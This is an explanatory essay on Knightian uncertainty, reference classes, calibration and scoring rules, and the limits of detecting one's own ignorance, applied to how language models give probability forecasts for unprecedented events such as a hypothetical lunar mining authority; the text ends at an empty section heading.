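# Whether language models can recognize situations that no reference class covers

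## Risk, unmeasurable uncertainty and reference classes

People now ask language models whether it will rain, a company will default or a treaty will hold. The models generally answer, and they give a percentage if the user wants one. But a single event cannot show whether 70% was a good forecast. Checking that requires a group of comparable past cases with known outcomes, which philosophers and statisticians call a reference class. Sometimes no such group exists, because the situation is new or because the process behind the old cases has changed. Can a language model recognize such a situation, say so and act on it, or does it produce a number that looks like any other forecast?

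The probability that a fair coin lands heads follows from how the coin is made, so nobody has to toss it to find out. The probability of rain tomorrow can't be deduced, but weather services can count how often rain followed thousands of past days with similar pressure, wind and humidity. Now suppose that a group of governments founds an authority to lease mining sites on the Moon, the first institution of its kind. A forecaster asked whether it will fail in its first year has no earlier lunar leasing authorities to count. The forecaster can still answer 50% or 12%, and the number will look just like the ones for the coin and the rain.

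### Knight's distinction and Keynes's version

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight argued that business profit comes from hazards that nobody can pool. Ordinary hazards do not explain profit because businesses can turn them into predictable costs. A champagne maker loses some bottles to bursting, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, so the loss is a cost like wages or glass. A single house fire is unpredictable, but an insurer that covers enough houses can turn fires into a fixed cost too.

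Knight sorted probability judgments into three kinds by how well one can group the cases behind them. Throws of a perfect die are alike in every respect that matters, so anyone can calculate the odds beforehand. The chance of a fire can't be calculated from first principles, so an insurer has to count past cases. Knight called the third kind estimates, where there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory. The manufacturer does some figuring and reaches an opinion, but too few other decisions resemble this one for a count to be very informative. Knight reserved "risk" for the two measurable kinds and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable one, which later writers call Knightian uncertainty or sometimes deep uncertainty.

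Knight did not think the line between risk and uncertainty was sharp. He conceded that nothing is absolutely unique and that it is "always possible to form classes if the bars are let down". He also thought that people facing uncertainty still use numbers. A manufacturer forms an estimate and then judges how good it is, and he expresses that second judgment as "a ratio, expressed by a proper fraction", the same form as the odds on a die. Knight thought this shared form was why people confused uncertainty with risk.

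He also remarked that when a situation belongs to no class, the forecaster's own judgments may still form one, since we can group all of a person's past judgments and ask how often they were right. A language model that has answered thousands of questions with known outcomes has such a record. But he added that the record belongs to a more or less defined field of prediction. Further rain forecasts, however many, can't establish whether a record earned on rain and elections carries over to the lunar authority.

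Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, used examples to explain what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. The prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention are all uncertain. On these, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". The economist Sheila Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads him as treating quantifiable risk as the special case and uncertainty as a matter of degree everywhere else. On that reading, rain falls somewhere in the middle, which seems right because forecasters have a great deal of history to use in predicting tomorrow's weather, but less for a freak storm.

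People have to act anyway. Keynes wrote that they assume the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants, take current prices and opinion to be a correct summing-up of future prospects, and copy each other. The copying matters for language models because, where people have filled a gap in knowledge with a conventional opinion, the training text presumably contains the opinion far more often than any mention of the gap.

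### Two urns

Knight conceded that when only a single decision is at stake, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how a person acts. This seems to remove much of the reason for distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty. In his example, one man knows that an urn holds red and black balls but not how many of each, while another knows the proportions. Knight thought the first man would have to bet as if the chances were equal.

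The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg found in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many people do not bet that way. His version uses two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The bettor does not know the ratio in Urn I but knows that Urn II holds 50 of each. Drawing a ball of the winning colour pays $100. Within either urn, people typically do not care which colour they bet on. But most would rather draw from Urn II than from Urn I, whether the winning colour is red or black.

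Suppose the bettor assigns probability p to drawing red from Urn I. Preferring Urn II for the bet on red implies that p is below 0.5. Preferring Urn II for the bet on black implies that 1 − p is below 0.5, so p is above 0.5. No value of p is consistent with both preferences. A small minority prefers Urn I, the unknown urn, for both bets, which is also inconsistent because it implies that p is above 0.5 for the first bet and below 0.5 for the second.

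People's bets on a single urn can be inconsistent with any one set of probabilities. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which implies P(red) > P(black). The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Since yellow adds the same probability to both bets, this implies P(black) > P(red).

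Ellsberg collected these answers informally, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", though he cited an almost identical experiment by John Chipman that supported them. He was more impressed that a number of sophisticated people kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict, including Leonard Savage, whose axioms of rational choice the choices violate. He concluded that people consider something besides how good the outcomes are and how likely they seem. He called it ambiguity, and it depends on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of their information. Some theorists regard the pattern as a mistake, and there is a separate dispute about whether any situation truly lacks a probability. But even if the choices are mistaken, people are acting on a difference that a probability of 50% doesn't capture.

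### What makes a reference class usable

It can be unclear which past cases count as "comparable". Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, describe an insurer who wants to know the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within twelve months. No past customer is identical to Alice, and there are many ways to choose customers who resemble her, each of which gives its own death rate. They also retell an old puzzle about whether Alfred paid to attend a rodeo. Of everyone who attended, 99% failed to pay, compared with 10% of the boy scouts and a third of the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout there. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the most specific class for which there are reliable data, but this doesn't settle whether to use the rate for scouts or for Canadians, because neither group is a subset of the other.

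They argue that the difficulty shrinks for anyone who makes many predictions. If two models disagree about a large number of people, those people form a class themselves, and their outcomes will count against at least one of the models. This helps hospitals and insurers, but it doesn't help with the lunar authority, because there is only one. Someone could group it with new intergovernmental bodies, with licensing regulators, or with the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor. The failure rates would differ, and there would be no series of lunar authorities to show which rate to trust.

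A calibratable reference class, meaning one that can test a forecaster, needs enough cases. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, the observed rate in a sample of 20 will commonly fall anywhere from 50% to 90%, because the standard error, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), is about ten percentage points. With 500 cases, the range narrows to roughly 66% to 74%. The cases also need to have resolved. Forecasts about 2050 can't be scored yet, however many there are.

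The process behind the cases must also have stayed the same, and the tally alone does not show whether it has. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then sent to Boston in winter. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is now given. Rudner and Toner point out that a model that was well calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay so on data that differ in some meaningful way. Economists call a permanent change in the process itself a structural break. A structural break is easier to miss than an empty class because the old cases are still there, as numerous as before.

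### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is useful because people act on the probabilities. Rudner and Toner note that a doctor will treat a patient whose scan indicates a 0.1% chance of eye disease differently from one whose scan indicates a 30% chance, although neither patient is likely to have it.

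The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. One sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (bin size / N) × |share that happened − average stated probability|

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

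Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both. Discrimination, a different quality, is how well the forecast probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. One common measure, AUROC, is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. A forecaster who cannot tell the two apart scores 0.5.

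Here are three imaginary forecasters over the same 100 days, 30 of them wet.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain, and how often it rained | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% on 60 days (rain on 6); 60% on 40 days (rain on 24) | 0 | 0.150 | 0.79 |
| B | 30% on all 100 days (rain on 30) | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| C | 5% on 60 days (rain on 6); 90% on 40 days (rain on 24) | 0.15 | 0.188 | 0.79 |

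Forecaster B states the base rate of rain every day, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make the same point about language models in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. Forecaster C separates wet days from dry ones exactly as well as A does, and although its probabilities are too extreme, it still beats B on the Brier score.

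The Brier score rewards both qualities because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best (lowest) score when they state the probability they believe. If the true probability is q, a forecaster who states p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second term comes from chance, so no skill can reduce it, and for a fair coin it is 0.25.

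All of these measures need many outcomes, and the lunar authority will supply only one. A forecaster who gave it a 50% chance of surviving will score 0.25 whether it survives or fails. Even where outcomes are plentiful, developers often don't report calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration measurements in any of them.

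### The same number with different support

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process, as with the coin, and more knowledge would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Uncertainty about the mix of balls in Urn I is epistemic, since a bettor who could count the balls would know the mix.

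Uncertainty is Knightian when nothing supports a particular probability, so epistemic uncertainty may or may not be Knightian. If the bettor learns that someone picked Urn I at random from a warehouse of a thousand urns whose contents are on file, the bettor still does not know the mix in this urn but can calculate odds from the records. The bet has then become a risk. For the lunar authority, there is no comparable set of recorded cases from which to calculate odds.

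Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that their field's methods hardly address Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian methods, for example, spread probability over hypotheses that somebody has to define in advance, so they leave out possibilities nobody thought of. The researchers equate Knightian uncertainty roughly with "unknown unknowns", outcomes that one cannot even list. This is narrower than the original idea, which also covers cases where the outcomes are easy to list but there is no reference class from which to take the odds, such as whether the lunar authority fails in its first year.

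Much of the difference between 50% on the coin and 50% on the authority is in how far new evidence would move each number. A thousand more tosses of a coin known to be fair would leave its probability at 50%, while one leaked budget could move the authority's to 20% or 85%. The coin's 50% has what Keynes called the weight of an argument, which the authority's lacks. New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability. A single percentage doesn't show weight, and one proposed remedy is to report a whole set of admissible probabilities, called a credal set.

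The standard rule for when a system should abstain has the same gap. In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out where to set that threshold. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and abstaining carries a penalty of c. An answer with probability p of being right has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer when p is greater than 1 − c. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the threshold is 80%. If a benchmark scores "I don't know" the same as an error, c is 1 and the threshold is zero, so the system should always guess.

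Chow's rule is the best policy when p is accurate, but it has no term for doubt about p itself. A model that puts 95% on the authority surviving its first year will answer, regardless of how it arrived at that number. At 50%, the rule abstains on both the authority and the coin, although "50%" is a complete answer to a question about the coin's odds. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend abstention for aleatoric uncertainty, and retrieval or further training for epistemic uncertainty. This advice suits the ambiguous questions they have in mind, but abstention is a poor response to the coin, and there is no record of the authority's failure rate to retrieve.

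### Four things "recognizing" could mean

When someone claims that a model recognizes, or fails to recognize, a situation that no reference class covers, the claim may be about any of four abilities. A model can easily have one of them without the others, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the rest.

One is detecting that something has changed, either because new cases no longer resemble the old ones or because they resemble them but turn out differently. A statistical monitor can do this for rain without understanding language, given enough days of data. It can't do this for the lunar authority, because there is no earlier data to compare against.

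Another form of recognition is classifying the uncertainty correctly. For example, a user describes the coin, the rain and the authority, and the model correctly identifies the kind of uncertainty each involves. Success on familiar examples is weak evidence, since the die and the burning house have been in textbooks for a century and a model may have learned the passage. New cases make a better test, as do cases that look novel but have a suitable reference class.

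A stricter test is whether the model's answer includes a warning that no reference class applies, even when the user asks only for the chance that the authority will fail. Some systems cannot give such a warning because of how they are built. Rudner and Toner describe a program that reads handwritten zip codes and must divide its score among ten digits even when a squashed bug covers the page. A language model can write the warning unless the user insists on a bare number. The test also needs the coin as a control, because the same warning about both the coin and the authority would give the user no information about either.

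A model that recognizes that no reference class applies also has to act accordingly. Depending on the task, that might mean withholding a probability, asking for more information, keeping a decision reversible, or choosing a plan that holds up under many outcomes. During a long task, a model could correctly explain why nobody knows the odds for the lunar authority but still, three steps later, multiply its own 50% estimate into a budget as if it were as well founded as the odds of a coin toss.

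## Arguments over whether any situation lacks a probability

Many economists and statisticians would see nothing wrong with multiplying a 50% estimate for the lunar authority into a budget. They treat a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something, so anyone with an opinion about the authority has a probability for it, even without comparable cases. The economist Milton Friedman took this view, writing that he did not believe Knight's distinction was valid and that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". John Kay quotes Friedman and disagrees with him in *Radical Uncertainty*, an essay about the book of the same name that he and Mervyn King published in 2020. Kay adds that the claim mattered a lot to economists because modern portfolio theory and the capital asset pricing model depend on it.

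### The betting argument

Friedman's "as if" means that if people's choices are consistent, they will look as though they were based on numbers, even if people have no numbers in their heads. Suppose people can choose between winning $100 if the lunar authority fails in its first year and winning $100 if they draw a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, a known number of which are red. With one red ball in the urn, most people would rather bet on the authority failing, and with 99 they would rather bet on the urn. If a person switches at 30 red balls, that person's subjective probability of failure is 30%. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that people act as if a single probability distribution covered every possible state of the world if their preferences obey a short list of axioms, which Ellsberg's bettors break.

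Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who worked on subjective probability between the wars, argued for obeying the rules of probability by showing that people whose probabilities don't fit together can accept bets that are sure to lose money. Suppose a forecaster is so unsure about the lunar authority that she gives it a 40% chance of surviving the year and a 40% chance of failing, and leaves the other 20% unassigned. A bookmaker writes two tickets, one that pays $1 if the authority survives and one that pays $1 if it fails. Each ticket is worth $0.40 to her, and the argument assumes that she will buy or sell at that price. If she sells him both, she receives $0.80 but must pay out $1 whether the authority survives or fails, so she loses $0.20.

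| | Authority survives | Authority fails |
|---|---|---|
| She receives for the two tickets | +$0.80 | +$0.80 |
| She pays on the "survives" ticket | −$1.00 | $0 |
| She pays on the "fails" ticket | $0 | −$1.00 |
| Net | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

She has lost 20 cents before the authority opens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example of the opposite case, in which a person believes both a statement and its denial to degree 0.51, and so pays $1.02 for a pair of tickets that will return exactly $1. By a general theorem, a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against any set of betting prices that violates the axioms of probability. The encyclopedia also explains the converse theorem, that nobody can construct one against prices that obey the axioms.

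The converse theorem also implies that a bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit against a forecaster who gives the authority a 1% chance of failing and a 99% chance of surviving, or against one who reverses the two figures. The betting argument therefore gives the modest forecaster a reason to make her probabilities add up to 100%, but it does not help her choose them.

It also depends on her being willing to take either side of a bet at the same price. Suppose she would pay up to $0.40 for each ticket but would not sell one for less than $0.60. If she buys both, she spends at most $0.80 and collects $1. If she sells both, she takes in at least $1.20 and pays out $1. The bookmaker cannot guarantee her a loss, and the gap between her prices reflects a doubt that a single price would hide. Decision rules exist for people who hold a set of probabilities in this way.

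Kay says that rational people do not bet on most things, and that the usual rational response to uncertainty is "I don't know". Anyone who offers a bet probably knows more than the person invited to take it. He quotes a Damon Runyon character whose father warned him to refuse if a stranger with a sealed deck of cards bet that the jack of spades would jump out and squirt cider in his ear, because the stranger would win. According to the encyclopedia, an incoherent person can indeed avoid the loss by declining to bet, and a careless bookmaker could take the wrong side of every bet and give that person a guaranteed profit. The philosopher Alan Hájek, who named this the Czech book, showed that the argument can be repaired by assuming that people accept every bet that looks fair or favourable to them, but Kay denies that they do.

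Declining isn't always possible, though. Suppose a mining company has until Friday to apply for a lunar lease. Applying costs $1 million and brings in $5 million if the authority survives and nothing if it fails. If only money matters, the company's decision shows whether it is acting as if the chance of survival is above or below 20%. Friedman is right to that extent, but the decision doesn't show a more exact figure. A director who believes 25% and one who believes 90% would both sign the application, and so would one who has no figure in mind and is afraid of being left behind. A user who insists on a percentage from a language model also forces a choice. The answer is more exact than what the company's decision shows, but it isn't based on better information.

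LeRoy and Singell argued in 1987 that Knight never denied that people act as if they had subjective probabilities. Kay calls this rewriting history, but Knight's remark about a man who has to bet on an urn of unknown proportions gives their reading some support. Their reading does not make Knight's claim about estimates without a valid reference class any less true.

### Outcomes nobody can list

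Kay and King's best example is the invention of the wheel. Nobody could have discussed its probability beforehand, because "to identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." Lehman and colleagues, who quote this passage, add the example of a caveman who has to estimate the year graphics chips will appear. The betting argument doesn't apply in such cases, because no bookmaker can offer a bet on an event that nobody can describe.

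Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the most advanced AI systems pose a problem of this kind. A regulator considering a new drug that may damage the liver knows what liver damage is, but not how often the drug will cause it. For AI, they argue, many of the possible harms are ones that nobody has yet imagined. A probability measure needs a set of distinct events that someone can articulate, so nobody can assign probabilities to these harms until someone describes them. They propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers for part of this. In 2024 its terrorism insurance programme had them estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over a particular street corner in Atlanta. The method identifies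 more events, but an underwriter's estimate of the likelihood of a scenario that has never happened is an opinion that no tally of past cases can check.

A subjectivist can answer the wheel by having the forecaster add one more item to the list, "something I haven't thought of", and put 20% on it. This is more sensible than spreading 100% over the outcomes that happen to come to mind. But to apply Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, the forecaster has to say how probable that evidence would be under each hypothesis. There is no way to work out how likely a leaked budget would be if the truth is something nobody has thought of, so the forecaster has no principled way to update the 20%.

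In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) imagines someone in about 1823 wondering whether physics will be the fastest-moving science two centuries later. They divide the probability among the sciences they know and the ones they can imagine, but never think of computer science. Ngo suggests dividing the probability for such questions among "yes", "no" and "this is the wrong question to ask". The forecaster can't get the third probability from a model of the subject, because it reflects doubt about whether the model has the right parts. Ngo would base it on the kind of evidence behind the model, such as how long the forecaster has thought about the topic and how many successful predictions the model has made.

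Some of Kay's examples are weaker than the wheel. He says it makes no sense to ask how probable it was that a pandemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019. That may be true for that city in that month, but influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and four in a century give some basis, though a poor one, for estimating the chance of one in the next decade. Kay also calls it meaningless to say that Philadelphia has a 0.7 probability of being the capital of Pennsylvania, because it either is the capital or it isn't. (The capital is Harrisburg.) This seems wrong for a language model. If a model has answered ten thousand questions about capitals and its confidence is well calibrated, a user can use the 0.7 to judge how far to trust the answer. Although the fact was settled long ago, the 0.7 can still be checked against a class of similar answers.

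### Every probability needs a class

If the forecaster has to find a reference class, someone has to choose it. The lunar authority, like Alfred at the rodeo, fits more than one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of new intergovernmental bodies and 30% of new licensing agencies close within a year. The midpoint, 17.5%, is no better supported than either figure.

Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem arises for everyone, not only for people who define probability as frequency. On the classical view, which counts equally possible cases, someone has to decide how to divide up the cases. On the view that probability is a physical tendency, someone has to say which kind of set-up has the tendency, and the authority is an instance of many kinds. Subjectivists avoid the problem if they allow any coherent opinion, but then their theory is no guide to what to believe. If they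 require opinions to follow the evidence, they have to say whether to follow the 5% or the 30%. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about a proposal in medicine to avoid the problem by reading a patient's probabilities as credences. A doctor who reads them that way still has to decide which objective considerations should guide the judgment.

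Hájek's argument only partly favours Knight. If every probability depends on a reference class, then the coin's does too, and the coin and the lunar authority are the same kind of case. They still differ, because every sensible way of classifying the coin gives about the same probability and more tosses can decide between any two that disagree, while neither is true of the authority.

### The class of things that looked unprecedented

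A subjectivist can concede that the authority has no close precedents and look for distant ones. People have often faced situations that looked new to them. The subjectivist could put all of those in one class, see how forecasts about them turned out, and adjust the present forecast accordingly. Any case that looks unprecedented belongs to this class by definition.

The method can work. Suppose a forecaster marks 400 questions as having no good precedent before learning any outcomes. She is 80% confident in each answer but is right only 60% of the time. With 400 cases, the standard error is about two and a half percentage points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, and next time she should say 60% instead of 80%. She has turned part of her ignorance into a measurable risk. A language model could do the same with thousands of questions. Someone who cares about average performance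 over many such questions, as a forecasting firm might, needs little more than this.

She has measured how often her own answers are right. The class contains no base rate for failing in the first year, or even for "yes", because one person may ask whether the authority will fail and another whether it will survive, so the same outcome counts as a yes for one and a no for the other. The rule that unprecedented things seldom happen has the same weakness, since one can describe almost any future as unprecedented in some respect, even one where little changes for fifty years.

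Most people who make this reply rely on a dozen remembered examples rather than 400 marked questions. With 12 cases and a 60% success rate, the standard error is 14 points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 32% to 88%. People also more readily remember novelties that succeeded, such as the aeroplane, or that failed spectacularly. And whoever chooses the examples can get almost any answer. Someone who expects the authority to last will think of central banks and the Universal Postal Union, while someone who expects it to collapse will think of the League of Nations and bankrupt space companies. This is the same problem as with the 5% and the 30%, but with looser classes. A membership rule written down beforehand, and simple enough for a stranger to apply, would remove most of this freedom.

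Even a large, honestly chosen class can give a misleading probability for one of its members. The forecaster's 60% success rate could come from 200 questions on which she is right 95% of the time and 200 on which she is right 25% of the time. If she can't tell which group the lunar authority resembles, 60% is the best estimate she can get from her record, but a mining company that bets everything on it may be relying on a figure that describes neither group. She could try to find out whether the authority is unusual even among cases that look unprecedented, but that would require a smaller class of these unusual cases, and she would have to start the search for a good class again.

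High stakes make this worse. A calibration score counts every question equally, so a bad error on one question about a new pathogen can go unnoticed among 399 about product launches. High stakes can also change what happens, because governments step in and rivals respond, and they can give people who know more than the forecaster a reason to bet against her. A discount that she learned on low-stakes questions may be far too small for high-stakes ones.

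The wider class of unprecedented things is useful when someone has collected many cases in advance that differ from the new one about as much as they differ from each other. Without that record, appealing to the class only adds another opinion about the lunar authority.

### How people choose when the odds are unknown

Friedman's claim was about behaviour, so experiments can test it. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people in a laboratory investment game. Each subject repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in only one of three states. Subjects knew that the second state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds were split between the other two. Prices changed from round to round, which gave every subject many chances to choose inconsistently. The researchers compared the results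 with an otherwise identical experiment in which subjects knew that all three probabilities were one third.

They scored each subject by how much they would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradictions. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, while 0.9 means that the subject may have forgone up to 10% of the money. Only 20 of the 154 subjects were perfectly consistent with maximizing any sensible utility function, and none was perfectly consistent with expected utility. But the scores for expected utility were very similar to those in the experiment with known odds. This favors Friedman's view, since unknown probabilities did not make people noticeably less consistent.

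The results also give Ellsberg some support. When the odds were known, the standard alternatives to expected utility could improve on it only slightly. When the odds were unknown, 28.6% of subjects scored above 0.9 on expected utility, but 68.2% did so under a looser standard that lets a person hold several probability distributions at once. About half the subjects made choices that better fitted a model of ambiguity aversion, while the rest seemed to act on a single distribution.

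The subjects always knew that there were three possible states and the exact probability of one of them, and they had no reason to think either of the other two more likely. Their situation was much closer to Ellsberg's urns than to the wheel. The experiment therefore supports Friedman's "as if" for people who know every possible outcome, but doesn't show how people behave when they don't. It also measures only whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, so someone could score a perfect 1 with probabilities that were badly wrong.

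### Closed worlds in machine learning

Designers of learning systems often make the same assumption as the experimenters, that they can specify in advance what might happen. Lehman and colleagues call this a closed world. The standard theory of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, assumes that the cases it will meet later come from the same distribution as the examples. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the environment usually stays fixed and each episode is independent of the last. The usual objective also discounts later rewards:

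G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ is a number below 1. If γ is 0.99, a disaster 500 steps away counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one, so the system has in effect learned to ignore it.

Researchers train systems to withstand variation, but someone has to think of the variations first. Lehman and colleagues argue that this can backfire, because a system under strong pressure to do well in the anticipated cases benefits from treating them as the only cases. An airline that optimized for normal days would load just enough fuel to reach the destination. It would save a little money on every flight, but its planes would have no reserve if an airport closed unexpectedly. Before the 2007 mortgage crisis, lenders relied on models in which defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated, and they lent more because the models made the risk look contained.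 The researchers also point out that developers train one system and then deploy many copies, so a rare condition that would have caused one failure in training can cause hundreds on the same day. These examples illustrate a mechanism but don't measure how often training for known risks makes a system worse at handling unknown ones. Sometimes such training surely helps, just as spare fuel carried for one kind of emergency helps in others.

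Their mushroom example is closer to the question of recognition. A network learns to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. When it is given an unknown variety whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones, it classifies the mushroom as food because nothing in the measurements is unusual. A cautious forager would leave the mushroom alone because nobody has tried that species. A system that detected the novelty would still have to decide how to respond.

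They contrast machine learning with evolution. Zebra mussels reached the North American Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships in the late 1980s and spread rapidly through waters to which they had never adapted. On this account, evolution keeps producing varied ways of living, each a kind of bet on the future, and unforeseen conditions eliminate the bad ones. In machine learning, designers mostly collect problems, add whatever variations they can think of, train a single system on all of them and release it.

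The comparison somewhat overstates how well evolution handles surprises. People notice the mussels that clogged the water pipes, but not the animals that died in the ballast tank. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which lasted more than 200 million years and then went extinct. Life as a whole survives surprises while losing enormous numbers of individuals and species, and a hospital that relies on one model can't accept such losses. The mussel also doesn't know that it is somewhere new. Surprise and fear can make some animals cautious in an unfamiliar place, which is a rough form of the recognition one would want from a language model.

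A language model may not need special machinery to recognize situations that no reference class covers. It has read an enormous range of text, and what is new to its designers may resemble something in its training. Lehman and colleagues accept that broad data and large networks have produced abilities that the formal theory gave little reason to expect, and that this may be enough for much ordinary business. They also note that the training text probably includes Knight, so a model may have absorbed the idea of Knightian uncertainty and might attend to it more if a user asked. But they argue that models remained fragile in unfamiliar situations, and that reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because one can reason at length without noticing that the odds are unknown. Part of their evidence is now weaker. They cite the ARC prize, a set of puzzles meant to require skills with little support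 in the training data, but by their own account language models failed at it only "until recently".

Success on such puzzles is good evidence that broad training carries over to new tasks, but weaker evidence that a model can handle a case like the lunar authority. A solver can work out the right answer to an ARC puzzle from the examples provided, but the authority has no track record from which even a skilled solver could work out its failure rate. A model could be superb at ARC puzzles and still put a confident percentage on the authority's failure. Lehman and colleagues leave open the empirical question of whether reading about Knightian uncertainty makes a model any better at handling it.

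### A definition both sides can accept

To test models on this, researchers need a way to say which situations qualify, but they don't need to settle whether the lunar authority has a probability. A situation is outside any calibratable reference class if no class available to the forecaster supports an estimate that someone could check against outcomes. Both a subjectivist who puts 50% on the authority when deciding about a lease and Kay, who declines to give a number, can accept this definition.

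The word "available" makes the definition depend on the forecaster and the date. A question outside every class for one person may be inside one for a forecaster with 400 similar marked questions. A question about the capital of Pennsylvania is inside a class for a model with a long record on capitals. A question about a pandemic in the next decade is near the border, because there are only four past cases and travel and medicine have changed over a century. The question of whether the lunar authority will survive is outside, and would remain so even if a forecaster felt 95% sure that it would survive and turned out to be right.

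## Mathematical limits on detecting one's own ignorance

A forecaster who accepts this definition still has to work out which of her questions it covers. She could consider her past scores, whether new questions resemble old ones, or how unsure she feels. Mathematicians have found limits on each method, usually by showing that two very different situations can look exactly alike to the forecaster.

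### Calibration without knowledge

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible sequence of wet and dry days, and updates it as the weather comes in. A. P. Dawid showed in 1982 that she must be certain, by her own prior, that her forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that for every prior there is some weather that makes her forecasts miscalibrated. In his construction, a fixed rule turns each day's forecast into a different number, and it rains with that probability. When she says 30%, for example, it rains 80% of the time. She still expects to be calibrated, and Dawid had already noted that she can't adjust later forecasts to make up for past errors without becoming incoherent.

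A simpler opponent can defeat any deterministic forecaster, one who uses a fixed rule to turn the record so far into a single probability. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so every forecast is at least 50 points away from the frequency of rain on the days it is given. Real weather doesn't react to forecasts this way, but people sometimes react in ways that make a forecast wrong. If donors withhold grain after a 10% forecast of famine and send it after a 90% forecast, the forecasts will fail in the same way.

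In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra treated forecasting as a game against Nature. They proved that a forecaster who may randomize can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather. Nature wins if she may not. The paper appeared in 1998, seven years after the technical report. In *Calibrated Forecasts*, Hart (2022) recalls that journals kept rejecting it, saying the result "cannot be true".

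Randomizing helps because the opponent sees everything the forecaster does except her random draws, as Gupta and Ramdas explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022). Suppose she tosses a coin each day to decide whether to forecast a 49% or 51% chance of rain. The opponent has to choose the weather before seeing the toss, so he can't make it rain on the 49% days and keep it dry on the 51% days. If he makes it rain on half of all days, both forecasts will be about right. If he makes it rain more often, she raises both numbers.

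Hart's 1995 proof has two steps. The first assumes that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy, including the probabilities behind any random choices he makes. She can then calculate each day's chance of rain and announce it to the nearest 10%, so she says 70% when the chance is between 65% and 75%. Over enough of those days, the share with rain will typically be within 5 points of the calculated chances, which puts it between 60% and 80%, or within 10 points of her forecast. The second step removes the assumption by using John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers two-player games with finitely many moves. The theorem implies that if a player who may randomize has a good reply to every strategy of the opponent, she also has a single strategy that is good against all of them. Hart showed that N³ days are enough to reduce the expected calibration error to 1/N, which means 1,000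 days for an error of 10 points and a million days for an error of one point.

Good calibration isn't enough to identify an expert. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) states that "a strategic non-informed meteorologist can mimic an expert one". The theorem holds even if the causes of the weather change every week, so a well-calibrated record doesn't show that the forecaster understands the process, or that there is a lasting process to understand. Language models presumably don't become calibrated by using this strategy, but a good calibration score alone can't establish how they became calibrated. The strategy also requires the forecaster to see every day's outcome, so it doesn't help with the lunar authority.

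### Which cases to count together

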